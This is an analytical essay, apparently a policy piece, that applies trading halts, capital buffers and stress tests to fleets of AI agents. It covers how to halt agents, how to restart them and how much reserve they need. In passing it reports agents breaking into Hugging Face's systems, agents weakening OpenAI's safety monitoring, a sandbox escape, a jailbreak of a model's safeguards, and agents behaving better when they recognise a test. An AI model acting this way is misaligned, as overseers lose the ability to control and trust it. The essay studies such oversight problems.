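Coordinating halts across trading venues has a better record. Subrahmanyam's model predicts that if traders expect a halt, some will move to a smaller market and make it more volatile. The flash crash showed what can happen when futures pause but shares keep trading. Two decades earlier, Moser (1990) had warned that halts disrupt the normal link between the two markets. American venues now stop together during the day, but they still reopened at noticeably different times after the four halts in March 2020. *Market-wide circuit breakers*, by the trading firm Optiver, proposes extending this coordination to the hours before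 the market opens, when the selling that led to three of those halts had already begun.

The reopening procedure may be the most neglected part of a trading halt. A single auction, like Korea's, lets buyers and sellers trade at one price instead of racing to trade first. After August 2015, American exchanges changed their rules so that a paused share stays paused everywhere until its main exchange reopens it, and that exchange gets more time if the orders are too unbalanced. In Hong Kong, when a large company's share price moves too far, trading continues for five minutes within a limited price range instead of stopping. Holders can still sell if someone will buy within that range, so they have less reason to sell early.

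All these procedures rely on buyers who disagree with the sellers. In 1987 and 2020, pension funds, dealers and individuals could look at the same price and reach a different view during the pause. If most potential buyers are agents that use similar models and read the same news, an auction may reveal a huge imbalance without attracting anyone to fill it, however long the halt lasts.

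## Could agents be halted outside a market?

Four things make a trading halt possible on an exchange. The exchange has a price to watch, it controls where trades happen, traders can safely do nothing for 15 minutes because they still own the same shares, and an auction can bring them back in an orderly way. A fleet of agents that writes code, makes payments or answers customers comes with none of these, so its operator has to build rough equivalents. Software engineers have long done this, and their records suggest that automated systems are often harder to restart than to stop.

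| Fleet | What to watch | Where to stop it | What a sudden stop may leave behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes code | Share of changes that people later undo | The system that releases new code | Records split between two databases |
| Makes payments | Money sent per minute | The bank or payment network | A transfer that nobody has recorded |
| Serves customers | Refunds granted per hour | The refund and account systems | A promise that nobody will keep |

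### What to watch

Most agent fleets have no signal as clear as a falling share price. A sudden rise in refunds could come from agents misreading a policy, or from a faulty product whose buyers deserve their money back.

Even a very accurate alarm would often halt agents by mistake. Suppose an automatic check runs on a fleet every minute and has a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the check would falsely stop the fleet about 53 times a year. If a real emergency happens once a year, 53 of every 54 halts are mistakes, and staff may learn to override them. A breaker triggered by any one of five unrelated indicators, each with the same error rate, would falsely stop the fleet about 263 times a year.

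One remedy is to wait for a second alarm before stopping anything. If false alarms in successive minutes were unrelated, two in a row would happen about once in 190 years. In practice they are often related, because a check that flags a busy sale as a fault at 10:00 will probably do so again at 10:01. Waiting also gives fast agents another minute to do damage.

The monitoring equipment can fail too. On 2 June 2026, a configuration change at OpenAI overloaded shared infrastructure, including a component that helps limit how many requests each customer can send. The system then rejected legitimate requests to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as over the limit (OpenAI, 2026). This false halt lasted about 50 minutes. Designers have to decide in advance whether agents should stop or carry on when the monitor breaks. Chemical plants commonly shut down if they lose power or a signal, according to *The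 Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people stop dangerous machines. The same rule may suit agents that move large sums, but it causes more false halts.

A mild first response makes false alarms less disruptive. A rate limit, which caps how many actions an agent can take per minute, delays work without interrupting it. This is a good reason to respond in steps, as Tomašev and colleagues propose, and Kohli's participation limit works similarly in a market. No threshold will catch everything, though. Perez describes an assistant that drifts from its task one reasonable step at a time, so that no single step justifies a stop.

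### Where to stop them

A company that runs the whole fleet can usually stop it. Perez points out that a model only produces output, and that an ordinary program has to act on it. Once someone cancels that program's access to a bank account, the program cannot make payments from that account, whatever the model produces.

When many companies run the agents, the provider of their shared model is the closest equivalent to an exchange. In June 2026, after researchers found a way around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered Anthropic, the model's provider, to bar foreign nationals from it and from Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days.

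The order stopped the model and running sessions began to fail, but new requests fell back to another model, according to The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026). Stopping one model is enough if the fault lies in that model, but it would do little about a rush by agents that are all reacting to the same news.

Outages offer more evidence, because they halt agents unintentionally. They are common. In one week of November 2026, Claude had problems for 78 minutes, and ChatGPT and Codex had problems for almost four and a half hours (IsAIDownNow, *Claude problems on 23 November 2026*, 2026; IsAIDownNow, *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026*, 2026). Customers can often switch to another provider. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok did fail together on one day in 2026, but *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026), published that day, noted that this was unusual.

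The failures on 3 September 2026 also affected two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code. *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026) calculated from the companies' records that all three providers had problems at once for 93 minutes, though the true overlap may have been shorter. OpenAI fixed its first fault after 34 minutes and later recorded a second, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Nobody has confirmed a common cause, although SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, apologized to "compute partners" affected by a failure at its Memphis data center.

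None of these reports gives the number of customers who switched to another provider. Ticong explains that software tied to one provider switches automatically only if engineers have set it up to. Otherwise it may stay down until they reroute it or the provider recovers. Services that switch requests between providers can also fail. OpenRouter (2026) acknowledged that its service, which passes customers' requests to many models, had outages of 38 and 35 minutes in February 2026 because of a fault in an outside system.

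Companies have good reason to prepare backup models, but each backup makes it harder to halt agents through a single provider. Stock traders weaken a halt in the same way when they move to a market that is still open. Blocking the agents' actions is therefore often better than switching off their model. A bank can hold every payment that agents request from its accounts, whichever model they use, but a wider halt would need several banks to act together.

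Blocking agents' actions can work even when nobody knows whose agents they are. In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Perez, Hugging Face noticed the break-in and shut it down before anyone knew who was behind it. Only four days later did OpenAI work out that the agents were its own. Because the block came after the break-in, it limited the harm but did not prevent it.

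Someone also needs the authority to order a halt. Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of harm from AI and found that in about 80 percent nobody stopped the system. The missing element was mostly legal authority in cases such as fraud and deepfakes, and mostly the technical ability to stop the system in cases involving physical harm or AI agents. The incidents vary widely and few resemble a fleet acting together, so the 80 percent figure does not predict how often a fleet would go unstopped.

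A stop command must also come from someone authorized to give it. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down and deleted its files because a stranger had changed their display name to match its owner's. A halt works only if agents comply, and OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring.

### What to do with half-finished work

Trained staff shut down a chemical plant in a fixed order, because an abrupt stop may cause the leak they want to prevent. Perez argues that agents pose a similar problem, since a halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent. For example, if a payment agent has asked a bank to make 200 transfers the next morning, switching off the agent does not cancel them.

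A sudden stop can also create new errors. If a coding agent is halfway through moving customer records, some customers may end up in the old database and others in the new one. A payment agent may stop after sending a transfer but before recording it, then send it again when it restarts. Engineers prevent the second payment by giving each request a unique number, so the bank can ignore any request whose number it has already processed. Requests that are safe to repeat in this way are called idempotent. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends this design for actions that should happen only once.

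For most faults, the operator should let each agent finish its current step and give it no new tasks. Escalators have a similar gradual stop for ordinary use, as well as an emergency button for an abrupt stop, which can make riders fall. An abrupt stop makes sense for agents when finishing the step would do harm, for instance because an attacker controls them. Neither kind of stop can undo irreversible harm, which Nagaraj and Lee would prevent beforehand.

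The choice is harder when agents provide critical services. Suppose a pharmacy's agents are helping 1,000 customers at once and only 50 employees can take over, each helping one customer at a time. A full halt would leave 950 people waiting, some of whom may need medicine urgently. In a partial halt, the agents could still tell customers whether an order is ready, while employees handled refunds and changes to prescriptions. One fleet may do both essential and non-essential work, so operators who want to spare essential activity, as Tomašev and colleagues propose, should decide before an emergency which actions are essential.

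Few rules guide decisions about halting AI agents. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk systems "in a safe state", but Perez finds that it does not specify who may order a suspension or when operation may resume. Perez examined 40 laws, policies and other governance documents, and only seven contain binding requirements about stopping. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when to restart.

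### What happens on restart

Work keeps arriving during a halt. Suppose that 10,000 agents each make two requests a minute to a shared database, and the operator pauses them for 15 minutes. If the work that would have produced those requests simply waits, there will be 300,000 of them when the agents return. The agents will also make 20,000 new requests a minute. If the database can handle 25,000, it has room for only 5,000 old ones:

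time to clear = waiting requests / (capacity − new requests) = 300,000 / (25,000 − 20,000) = 60 minutes

Each false alarm would therefore disrupt work for 75 minutes, not 15. At 53 false alarms a year, that comes to about 66 hours.

Recovery can also fail altogether, because software that gets no answer usually tries again. If the agents repeated just one in fifty of the waiting requests each minute, the 6,000 duplicates would exceed the spare capacity and the backlog would grow. Retries also multiply when one program calls another. In an example from AWS, a customer's request passes through five layers of software before it reaches a database. If the database is failing and each layer tries three times, the database receives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 requests instead of one.

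Engineers have several ways to prevent this. A software circuit breaker tracks how often calls to another service fail, and stops all calls when failures pass a threshold. Each program can have its own breaker, so nobody has to be in charge of the whole system. But AWS warns that a breaker makes software switch abruptly between two ways of working, which is hard to test and can make recovery much slower. AWS prefers to limit retries with a "token bucket". A program uses one token for each retry, and when the tokens run out, it can retry only at a fixed, slower rate.

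Programs can also wait longer after each failed attempt, but this doesn't help enough if they all wait the same amount of time. Suppose 10,000 agents lose their connection at noon and try again 60 seconds later. The service receives all 10,000 requests in the same second and may fail again. If each agent instead waits a random time between 0 and 120 seconds, the average wait is still 60 seconds, but only about 83 agents try again each second.

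Engineers call these random differences jitter. Like Kohli's varied overlay settings, they stop many programs from acting at the same moment. AWS also applies jitter to scheduled jobs, which otherwise tend to start together at midnight or at the beginning of each minute. Spreading these jobs out let two of its services do the same work with less server capacity, although AWS doesn't say how much less. For these jobs, each machine's delay stays the same from run to run, because engineers can more easily find the cause of an overload that follows a pattern.

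Outages provide the best measurements of what happens without an orderly restart. On 19 October 2025, a hidden defect in the automated system that manages internet addresses for an AWS database made the database unreachable in Northern Virginia, as InfoQ (2025) reported. The database's errors lasted less than three hours, but the whole disruption lasted 14 and a half hours, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025).

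One reason was a backlog. While the database was down, thousands of machines lost the short-term registrations they need to take on new work. When the database came back, the system that manages the machines tried to renew all the registrations at once and became too overloaded to make progress, according to *Inside AWS Latest Outage*, an account by the software vendor Panto. Engineers had to restrict incoming work and restart parts of that system. They gradually eased the restrictions during the afternoon, and some services still had old work to process after everything was running again, Converge Digest reported.

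A shorter outage at OpenAI is closer to the problem of halting agents, because a circuit breaker helped to cause it. The breaker had paused some of the operations that assign computers to different models. During the pause, other automated systems kept queueing instructions based on outdated information. When the breaker was released on 4 March 2026, the system carried out the whole queue at once and took many of the computers out of service. OpenAI (2026) says that the disruption lasted about 30 minutes and that it is adding safeguards against running large batches of queued actions after a long pause.

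A purchasing fleet could make the same mistake by placing all the orders it prepared before a halt, at prices that no longer apply. The agents would be safer if they discarded old plans and looked at the situation again, which would also speed up recovery. If four fifths of the 300,000 waiting requests were out of date and the operator dropped them, the database could clear the rest in 12 minutes.

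OpenAI reports using some of these remedies in two outages. On 10 February 2026, demand exceeded the capacity of one of its GPT-5.2 services, so it turned away some requests and switched off some automatic retries to restore stability. In the other outage, retries and other automatic behavior made an overload worse and prevented a smooth recovery, so engineers gradually moved traffic to healthier equipment. Neither case had a comparison without the remedy, so we can't tell how much time it saved.

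When ordinary software meets an error, it repeats the same request, whereas an AI agent may try a different tool or approach. A limit on repeated requests might miss these attempts, so the operator may need to limit the agent's total number of actions. These remedies deal only with overload. If the fault that led to the halt remains, the fleet will repeat the harm even if it restarts smoothly.

An operator can deal with the fault before ending a halt, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. It trained a new safety filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The government allowed a set of US organizations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned for everyone on 1 July, with a temporary cap on use under many subscriptions. The new filter also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding. An agent that worked well before the halt could therefore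 fail at the same task afterwards, so operators would need to retest their agents before returning them to full speed.

Some agents may also need a person to reconnect them. After the September outage, OpenAI warned that some people who controlled Codex remotely might have to pair their mobile devices with it again. If 1 percent of the agents in a fleet of 10,000 each needed ten minutes of help, the restart would take almost 17 hours of staff time.

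## Can a buffer absorb what agents do wrong?

A trading halt is meant to stop a loss from growing, while a capital buffer pays for a loss that has already happened. Banks' experience suggests that buffers help them keep lending in a crisis but do little to slow the boom beforehand. For AI agents, reserves of money, staff and computing capacity could cover some kinds of harm. These reserves would have to be far larger if many agents can fail together, and it is hard to say what "good times" and "bad times" would mean for agents.

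### How regulators set the buffer

The main guide to the countercyclical buffer is the credit-to-GDP gap. In an invented country, households and companies owe 156 percent of GDP, and the long-run trend is 150 percent, so the gap is 6 points. The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) suggests no buffer until the gap reaches 2 points. The rate then rises in a straight line to 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets at a gap of 10 points:

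buffer rate = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

A gap of 6 gives a rate of 1.25 percent.

Policymakers start with the formula but also use other data and their own judgment, an approach the ECB calls "guided discretion". Banks normally get up to a year's notice of an increase, but a cut takes effect at once. Officials look at losses and market stress to decide when to release the buffer. They can't wait for the gap to close, because in a recession GDP may fall faster than debt and push the ratio up.

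Authorities can also target one type of lending, such as mortgages. Under the sectoral version that the BIS describes, the extra capital a bank must hold depends on how much it has lent to the risky sector, so a bank with few mortgages would need little extra capital.

Economists have criticized the credit-to-GDP gap as a poor match for the buffer's purpose, an unreliable warning of crises in emerging economies, and hard to measure. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, an article in the BIS's quarterly review, accepts many of these points but finds the gap a robust single indicator across many countries and crises. It adds that some critics misunderstand the buffer's objective. According to the ESRB, the buffer is meant to help banks absorb unexpected losses while they continue to lend; slowing the boom would be an additional benefit.

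### What happened when banks had buffers

Spain tried something similar before the Basel version existed. From 2000, its banks had to set money aside in good years for loan losses that had not yet appeared. Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues (2017) compared how much banks with different reserves lent to the same company, which separates a bank's willingness to lend from the company's need to borrow. In their working paper, they estimated that an extra percentage point of buffer raised the supply of credit to firms by 9 percentage points during the crisis. Employment at those firms was 6 points higher, and their chance of survival 1 point higher.

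Those are large benefits, but the reserves did not prevent Spain's property boom, and they were too small to cover the losses that followed. Spain later borrowed about €41 billion from the euro area's rescue fund to recapitalize its banks.

Switzerland was the first country to activate the Basel buffer. In 2013 it required banks to hold extra capital equal to 1 percent of their risk-weighted home mortgages, and it raised the rate to 2 percent the next year. Basten (2020) studied competing mortgage offers to the same borrowers and found that banks with little spare capital, and those that specialized in mortgages, raised their prices more than their competitors did. This moved some lending to stronger banks but did not seem to discourage weaker ones from making risky loans.

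The buffer does little to slow lending because it adds so little to the cost of a loan that few home buyers would change their plans. For example, a $500,000 mortgage with a risk weight of 35 percent counts as $175,000 of risk-weighted assets, so a 2 percent buffer adds $3,500 of capital. If capital costs the bank 8 percentage points a year more than borrowed money, the extra cost is $280 a year, or less than 0.06 percent of the loan.

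The buffer had its first broad test during the pandemic. On 11 March 2020 the Bank of England cut its buffer rate from 1 percent to zero and said this could support up to £190 billion of lending. Switzerland and several other countries also released their buffers that month. The United States had never raised its buffer rate above zero, so it had nothing to release. Lending mostly held up, but governments were also guaranteeing loans and central banks were supplying cheap money, so it is hard to tell how much the releases contributed.

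Banks were much less willing to use the other buffers, which they may draw on without a release if they accept limits on dividends and bonuses. Berrospide, Gupta and Seay (2021) found that American banks close to those buffers cut their loan commitments to small and medium-sized firms by 1.4 percent a quarter more than other banks did, and were 4 percent more likely to end a lending relationship. Permission to use a reserve may therefore achieve little if using it brings penalties or worries investors.

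More recently, Behn, Forletta and Reghezza (2024) similarly found that the buffer increases in the euro area after the pandemic had no significant effect on lending to companies. This suggests that regulators can build buffers without reducing such lending much, but it also confirms that buffers barely restrain a boom. In November 2024 the Basel Committee reported on countries that now keep the buffer above zero even in normal times, so that they can release it if a shock comes without a preceding lending boom. The Bank of England, which sets its buffer at about 2 percent in normal times, was still looking in December 2025 for ways to make banks more willing to use their buffers.

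### How much money would a fleet need?

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each has a 1 percent chance a year of making a $10,000 mistake. The expected loss is $100,000 a year. Bank regulators set capital for loans to cover losses in all but the worst 0.1 percent of years, and the company might do the same.

If the agents fail independently, about ten will fail in a typical year, and the chance of more than 21 failures is below 0.1 percent, so a reserve of $210,000 is enough. If the agents all fail together or not at all, there is a 1 percent chance of losing $10 million. To keep the chance of a shortfall below 0.1 percent, the company then needs a reserve of the full $10 million, almost 48 times as much. The expected loss is $100,000 in both cases.

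For the cases in between, bank regulators use a formula that treats each borrower's fate as a mixture of one shared shock and the borrower's own luck. Nagaraj and Lee identify this shared factor as the reason that a portfolio of small risks can fail together. For a large fleet, the formula gives the share of agents that fail at the 99.9 percent level:

share failing = Φ[(Φ⁻¹(p) + √w × Φ⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1 − w)]

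Here p is each agent's chance of failure, and w is the weight of the shared shock, from 0 to 1. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a position on the bell curve into a probability, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. With p at 1 percent and w at 0.1, the expression in square brackets is about −1.42, so 7.8 percent of the agents fail.

| Weight of the shared shock | Reserve for 1,000 agents |
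|---|---|
| 0 | $210,000 |
| 0.1 | about $780,000 |
| 0.3 | about $2.2 million |
| 0.5 | about $4.2 million |
| 1 | $10 million |

(The weight w applies to the hidden shocks. It is not the correlation r between decisions in the formula for the effective number.)

The bank formula may still require too small a buffer for agents, because a bad model update can affect every agent at once. Suppose one fifth of each agent's risk comes from a shared fault and the rest is its own. The shared fault then has a 0.2 percent chance of occurring in any year. That is above the 0.1 percent cut-off, so the company again needs $10 million.

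If the chance of the shared fault were only 0.05 percent, the required reserve would drop back to about $210,000. The fault would cause the same loss, but a reserve set by a 99.9 percent rule would not have to cover it. Nobody can yet estimate such chances for AI agents to within a factor of four, so a company could hold either amount and claim to meet the same standard.

### What could serve as a buffer

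A capital buffer helps only with harm that money can repair. Nagaraj and Lee argue that agents have no true equivalent of bank capital, partly because some of the harm they cause is irreversible. But many agents do ordinary commercial work, where money can often compensate for their mistakes.

Collateral is the simplest reserve. An operator deposits $10,000 for each agent, and anyone the agent harms is paid from that deposit. This works however many agents fail together, because each has its own deposit. But it is expensive, since an operator with 1,000 agents ties up $10 million, which at 5 percent interest costs $500,000 a year to cover an expected loss of $100,000. A deposit also covers only the loss that someone foresaw. An agent authorized to spend $10,000 might also leak a customer list worth far more.

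Insurance needs less money because it pools the risk. Suppose an insurer covers the 1,000 agents, and its investors want an 8 percent annual return on the money it sets aside beyond the expected loss. The premium before overheads is about $109 per agent if the agents fail independently and about $892 if they all fail together. An insurer that knew which agents shared a model could charge more for that shared risk, giving companies a reason to reduce it. If it didn't know, it might charge everyone close to $109 and go bankrupt in the year of the shared fault.

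The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large American insurers had asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could cope with a $400 million loss at one company, but not with an agent's mistake that caused 10,000 losses at once. Premiums also tend to rise after a disaster, when customers can least afford them. Without some public or long-term arrangement, insurance could therefore do the opposite of a countercyclical buffer.

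Operators could also pay into a shared reserve fund, as traders' brokers and banks do at a clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers. In September 2018 a single Norwegian electricity trader defaulted at Nasdaq's Nordic clearing house, and his losses exceeded his collateral by €114 million. Nasdaq paid the first €7 million, and the other members' fund paid the remaining €107 million, about two thirds of all it held. Members had to refill it within days. Clearing houses commonly make these funds large enough to cover the failure of their two largest members. A fund of that size could not cover the losses from a fault in a foundation model that most of its members used.

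Like banks with their buffers, operators might be reluctant to draw on the fund. If doing so brought an immediate demand for more money, they might hide a loss or delay a claim. The rules should set in advance who may release the money and how long members have to replace it.

Staff who can review agents' actions are a different kind of reserve. Suppose a fleet makes 100,000 decisions a day and refers 1 percent of them to reviewers, who can each handle 50 a day. The company needs 20 reviewers and employs 30 to be safe. A shared fault then raises the referral rate to 10 percent, or 10,000 cases a day. The 30 reviewers can check only 1,500 of these, so the backlog grows by 8,500 cases a day.

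The company would need 200 reviewers to keep up, or it could slow the fleet to 15,000 decisions a day, which would cut referrals to 1,500. Extra reviewers are thus most useful together with a rate limit. Unlike money, reviewers can stop a harmful action before it happens, but only if the agent waits for their answer. They can't replace backups, because, as Nagaraj and Lee point out, review capacity is no substitute for being able to undo an action.

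Spare computing capacity mainly protects against delay. In the earlier example of a fleet that restarts after a halt, the backlog of 300,000 requests took an hour to clear because the database had room for only 5,000 old requests a minute on top of the new ones. With room for 20,000, the backlog would clear in 15 minutes. Extra capacity doesn't help if the agents are ordering the wrong goods, because the database would process those orders faster too.

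| Reserve | Harm it could cover | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Collateral | Wrong payments, up to the deposit | Ties up a lot of money |
| Liability insurance | Compensation to customers and other firms | A shared fault could bankrupt the insurer |
| Shared reserve fund | A large loss at one or two operators | Too small if most members fail |
| Spare human review | Harmful actions that can wait for approval | Comes too late for fast actions |
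| Spare computing capacity | Delays and backlogs | Does not correct bad decisions |

These reserves could be worth holding to cover refunds, mistaken purchases and lost working time, but they would not bring back a hospital's records if the only copy were lost, or make leaked data secret again.

### Could growth in AI capability be the cycle?

A reserve can have a fixed size, but making it countercyclical requires someone to decide when times are good. Mehta proposes tightening controls on AI laboratories when capabilities surge, and OpenAI and Anthropic have recently debated how to measure such a surge.

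On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they write that they want to keep people in control, and that this is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a laboratory could pass each threshold only after showing that it had sufficient safeguards.

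OpenAI argues that careful laboratories will fall behind unless others accept the same rules. In September, after one of its agents broke out of a training sandbox, the company paused training and testing of its strongest models, and it says the pause hurt it competitively. But as Constantin notes, the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

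The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. It comes from the model's loss, the average error that training tries to reduce:

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 5 means the model's predictions of the next piece of text are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among five equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published the company's own scores the week before.

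Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he published Anthropic's figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but he saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

The first is that loss covers only pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text, and not reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks such as writing code and is rewarded for success. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, Kaplan gave examples from OpenAI's older models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.

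Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in OpenAI's perplexity scores, although they were released almost three years apart. Most of the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from later stages of training. A regulator who based a countercyclical rule on perplexity alone would have seen little change, and might have relaxed controls while models were learning to reason through long problems. Since GPT-5.3, the score has improved quickly.

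Kaplan also objects that a laboratory could easily game the measure by changing its training to worsen the score without worsening the model. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it assigns zero probability to any text containing one, but it could be extremely capable. A bank has less power over the credit-to-GDP gap, because it can adjust its own accounts but can't do much to change a whole country's debt. A laboratory, by contrast, would be reporting its own score. Mowshowitz adds that differences in training data and in how models divide up text already make scores hard to compare between companies.

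The last drawback is that a limit on pretraining alone could make agents more likely to fail. Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

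Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Using 19 reasoning models with publicly available weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, he estimated that scores on a broad capability index rose 6.9 points a year when perplexity stayed the same, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. A limit could therefore at most halve the speed of progress, if the result also holds for the leading closed models. Ivanov is unsure that it does, particularly because companies under a limit would work harder on whatever it didn't cover.

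Halving the speed could still be valuable, and Kaplan doesn't reject shared limits. He would also track what a finished model can do, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Using several measures would make gaming harder, but AI capability would still have no scale on which each step represents an equal improvement, as Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability*. A credit gap of 6 points is always the same amount of debt relative to GDP, but nobody can say whether a rise from 127 to 137 on a capability score is as large as one from 137 to 147. A "gap from trend" in capability would therefore depend on the chosen test.

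Even with a perfect measure, there would be no right time to release the buffer. Bank regulators release theirs when losses arrive, because banks need to spend the capital. After a serious AI incident, it would make sense to spend insurance money and call in extra reviewers, but not to relax testing or give agents more freedom. Limits like those OpenAI proposes are therefore more like a speed limit than a buffer. They might slow the build-up of risk, which bank buffers hardly do, but they would not pay for any damage.

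### Counting what agents are allowed to do

The spread of agents may be a better guide for setting the buffer than their capability. A model causes no refunds or mistaken payments until companies use it, however capable it is, and even a mediocre one can cause thousands if it has access to enough accounts. Operators also know how much money their agents can move without approval, and they can add it up.

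Companies' reliance on agents may grow the way lending does in a boom. A company tries a few agents, nothing goes wrong, and it then lets them make larger payments with fewer checks. Its record looks best just as the possible loss becomes largest, as Crockett said of banks near the peak of a boom.

Regulators could not simply copy the credit-to-GDP gap, because agents are too new to have a long-run trend and almost any growth would look like a boom. They could base the reserve on the amount at stake instead. For example, if a company's agents could move $100 million a day without approval, a 0.5 percent requirement would mean a reserve of $500,000. If the limit rose to $1 billion the next year, the reserve would have to rise to $5 million. As the pooled example showed, the right percentage would depend heavily on how many of the agents could fail together.

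Dollar limits would miss agents that give medical advice or manage power supplies, so those agents would need a different measure, such as the number of actions that nobody reviews. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish how well they oversee their agents' actions, how much AI research the agents do, and how they divide their computing power. The oversight figures could help show whether human review is keeping up with the agents' actions.

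The timing would also have to differ from banking, because a bank may have a year to meet a higher buffer, while a company can double its fleet of agents in an afternoon. It would be safer to give agents more spending authority only once the reserve is in place. A permanent minimum, like the one many bank regulators now prefer, would also avoid the need to spot a boom in time.

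## Can a stress test show how a fleet would behave in a crisis?

The right reserve for a fleet depends on how many agents could fail together, which an operator cannot learn from normal operation. The operator can try to estimate that number in advance with a stress test, which simulates a crisis. Stress tests of banks have been most useful when weak banks had to raise capital afterwards. They have been least useful when the real crisis differed from the scenario. AI agents are easier to test than banks in one respect, because a tester can copy them and run the same crisis thousands of times. But agents may recognise a test and behave better in it than they would in a real emergency.

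### From scenario to required capital

A bank stress test begins with a scenario, such as two years of recession with unemployment at 10 percent. The supervisor or the bank then estimates how much the bank would lose on each type of loan. Suppose a bank has $12 billion of capital and $100 billion of loans, all with a risk weight of 100 percent to keep the example simple:

| Loans | Amount | Share lost in the scenario | Loss |
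|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | $60 billion | 2% | $1.2 billion |
| Business loans | $30 billion | 8% | $2.4 billion |
| Credit cards | $10 billion | 20% | $2.0 billion |
| Total | $100 billion | | $5.6 billion |

If the bank also earns $1.6 billion over the two years, the capital result is:

capital after stress = 12 + 1.6 − 5.6 = $8 billion, or 8 percent of risk-weighted assets

The last step is to determine what the bank must do. The basic minimum is 4.5 percent, so this bank passes. Since 2020 the Federal Reserve has also added the projected fall in capital to the minimum a bank must hold in normal times. The fall here is 4 percentage points, so the bank would have to hold at least 8.5 percent, leaving aside dividends and other surcharges.

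A reverse stress test runs the same calculation backwards. The bank fails when its capital falls to $4.5 billion, which would take $9.1 billion of loan losses. If mortgages and credit cards did no worse than before, losses on business loans would have to reach almost 20 percent. The bank's staff then have to work out what could cause that, and may discover that a third of their business customers depend on one car manufacturer.

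### What bank tests have found and missed

In early 2009 investors did not know which large American banks could survive the financial crisis. The Federal Reserve tested 19 of them and estimated that they could lose about $600 billion over two years in a deeper recession. It told ten of the banks to raise $75 billion between them within six months, and the Treasury promised to supply whatever they could not raise from investors. Nearly all ten banks managed without further public money.

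Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve at the time, later called the exercise a turning point because it gave investors credible estimates of the banks' losses. Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010) found that investors had already worked out which banks were short of capital, but learned from the test how large the shortfalls were. The Treasury's promise also contributed to the recovery.

A European test the next year was much less convincing. It found that only seven of 91 banks needed more capital, €3.5 billion in total. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but four months later Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks.

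Regular testing also seems to make banks more cautious. Acharya, Berger and Roman (2018) found that tested American banks lent less, particularly to riskier borrowers. Cortés and colleagues (2020) found that the banks most affected by the tests moved small-business lending away from riskier areas, but other banks made up the difference. The risk may therefore have moved to banks outside the test.

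Silicon Valley Bank was outside it when it failed on 10 March 2023. After the government loosened the rules for banks of its size, its first supervisory test was not due until 2024. The bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise:

percentage change in price ≈ −duration × change in interest rate

Duration is roughly the average number of years until a bond's payments arrive. If a bond has a duration of six years, a rise of 2 percentage points in interest rates cuts its price by about 12 percent. The Federal Reserve's main scenarios for 2022 and 2023 had short-term rates staying near zero or falling back towards it, as they usually do in a recession, but the Federal Reserve actually raised them from near zero to more than 4.5 percent within a year. A test based on those scenarios could have made the bank look safer than it was.

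The test would also have missed the speed of the failure, because it projects capital over two years and the run took two days. Depositors withdrew $42 billion of about $170 billion on 9 March and tried to withdraw another $100 billion the next day.

A common test could also push banks towards common models. Bernanke warned in 2013 of a "model monoculture", in which banks copy the supervisor's model and all overlook the same risk. This was one reason the Federal Reserve kept the details of its models from banks. Secrecy makes it hard for banks to plan, though, and in October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing the models. Glasserman and Tangirala (2016) found that the results had become predictable anyway, because the losses projected for each bank were similar from one year to the next. A bank that can predict its result can adjust its business to suit the test without becoming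 much safer.

### When firms react to one another

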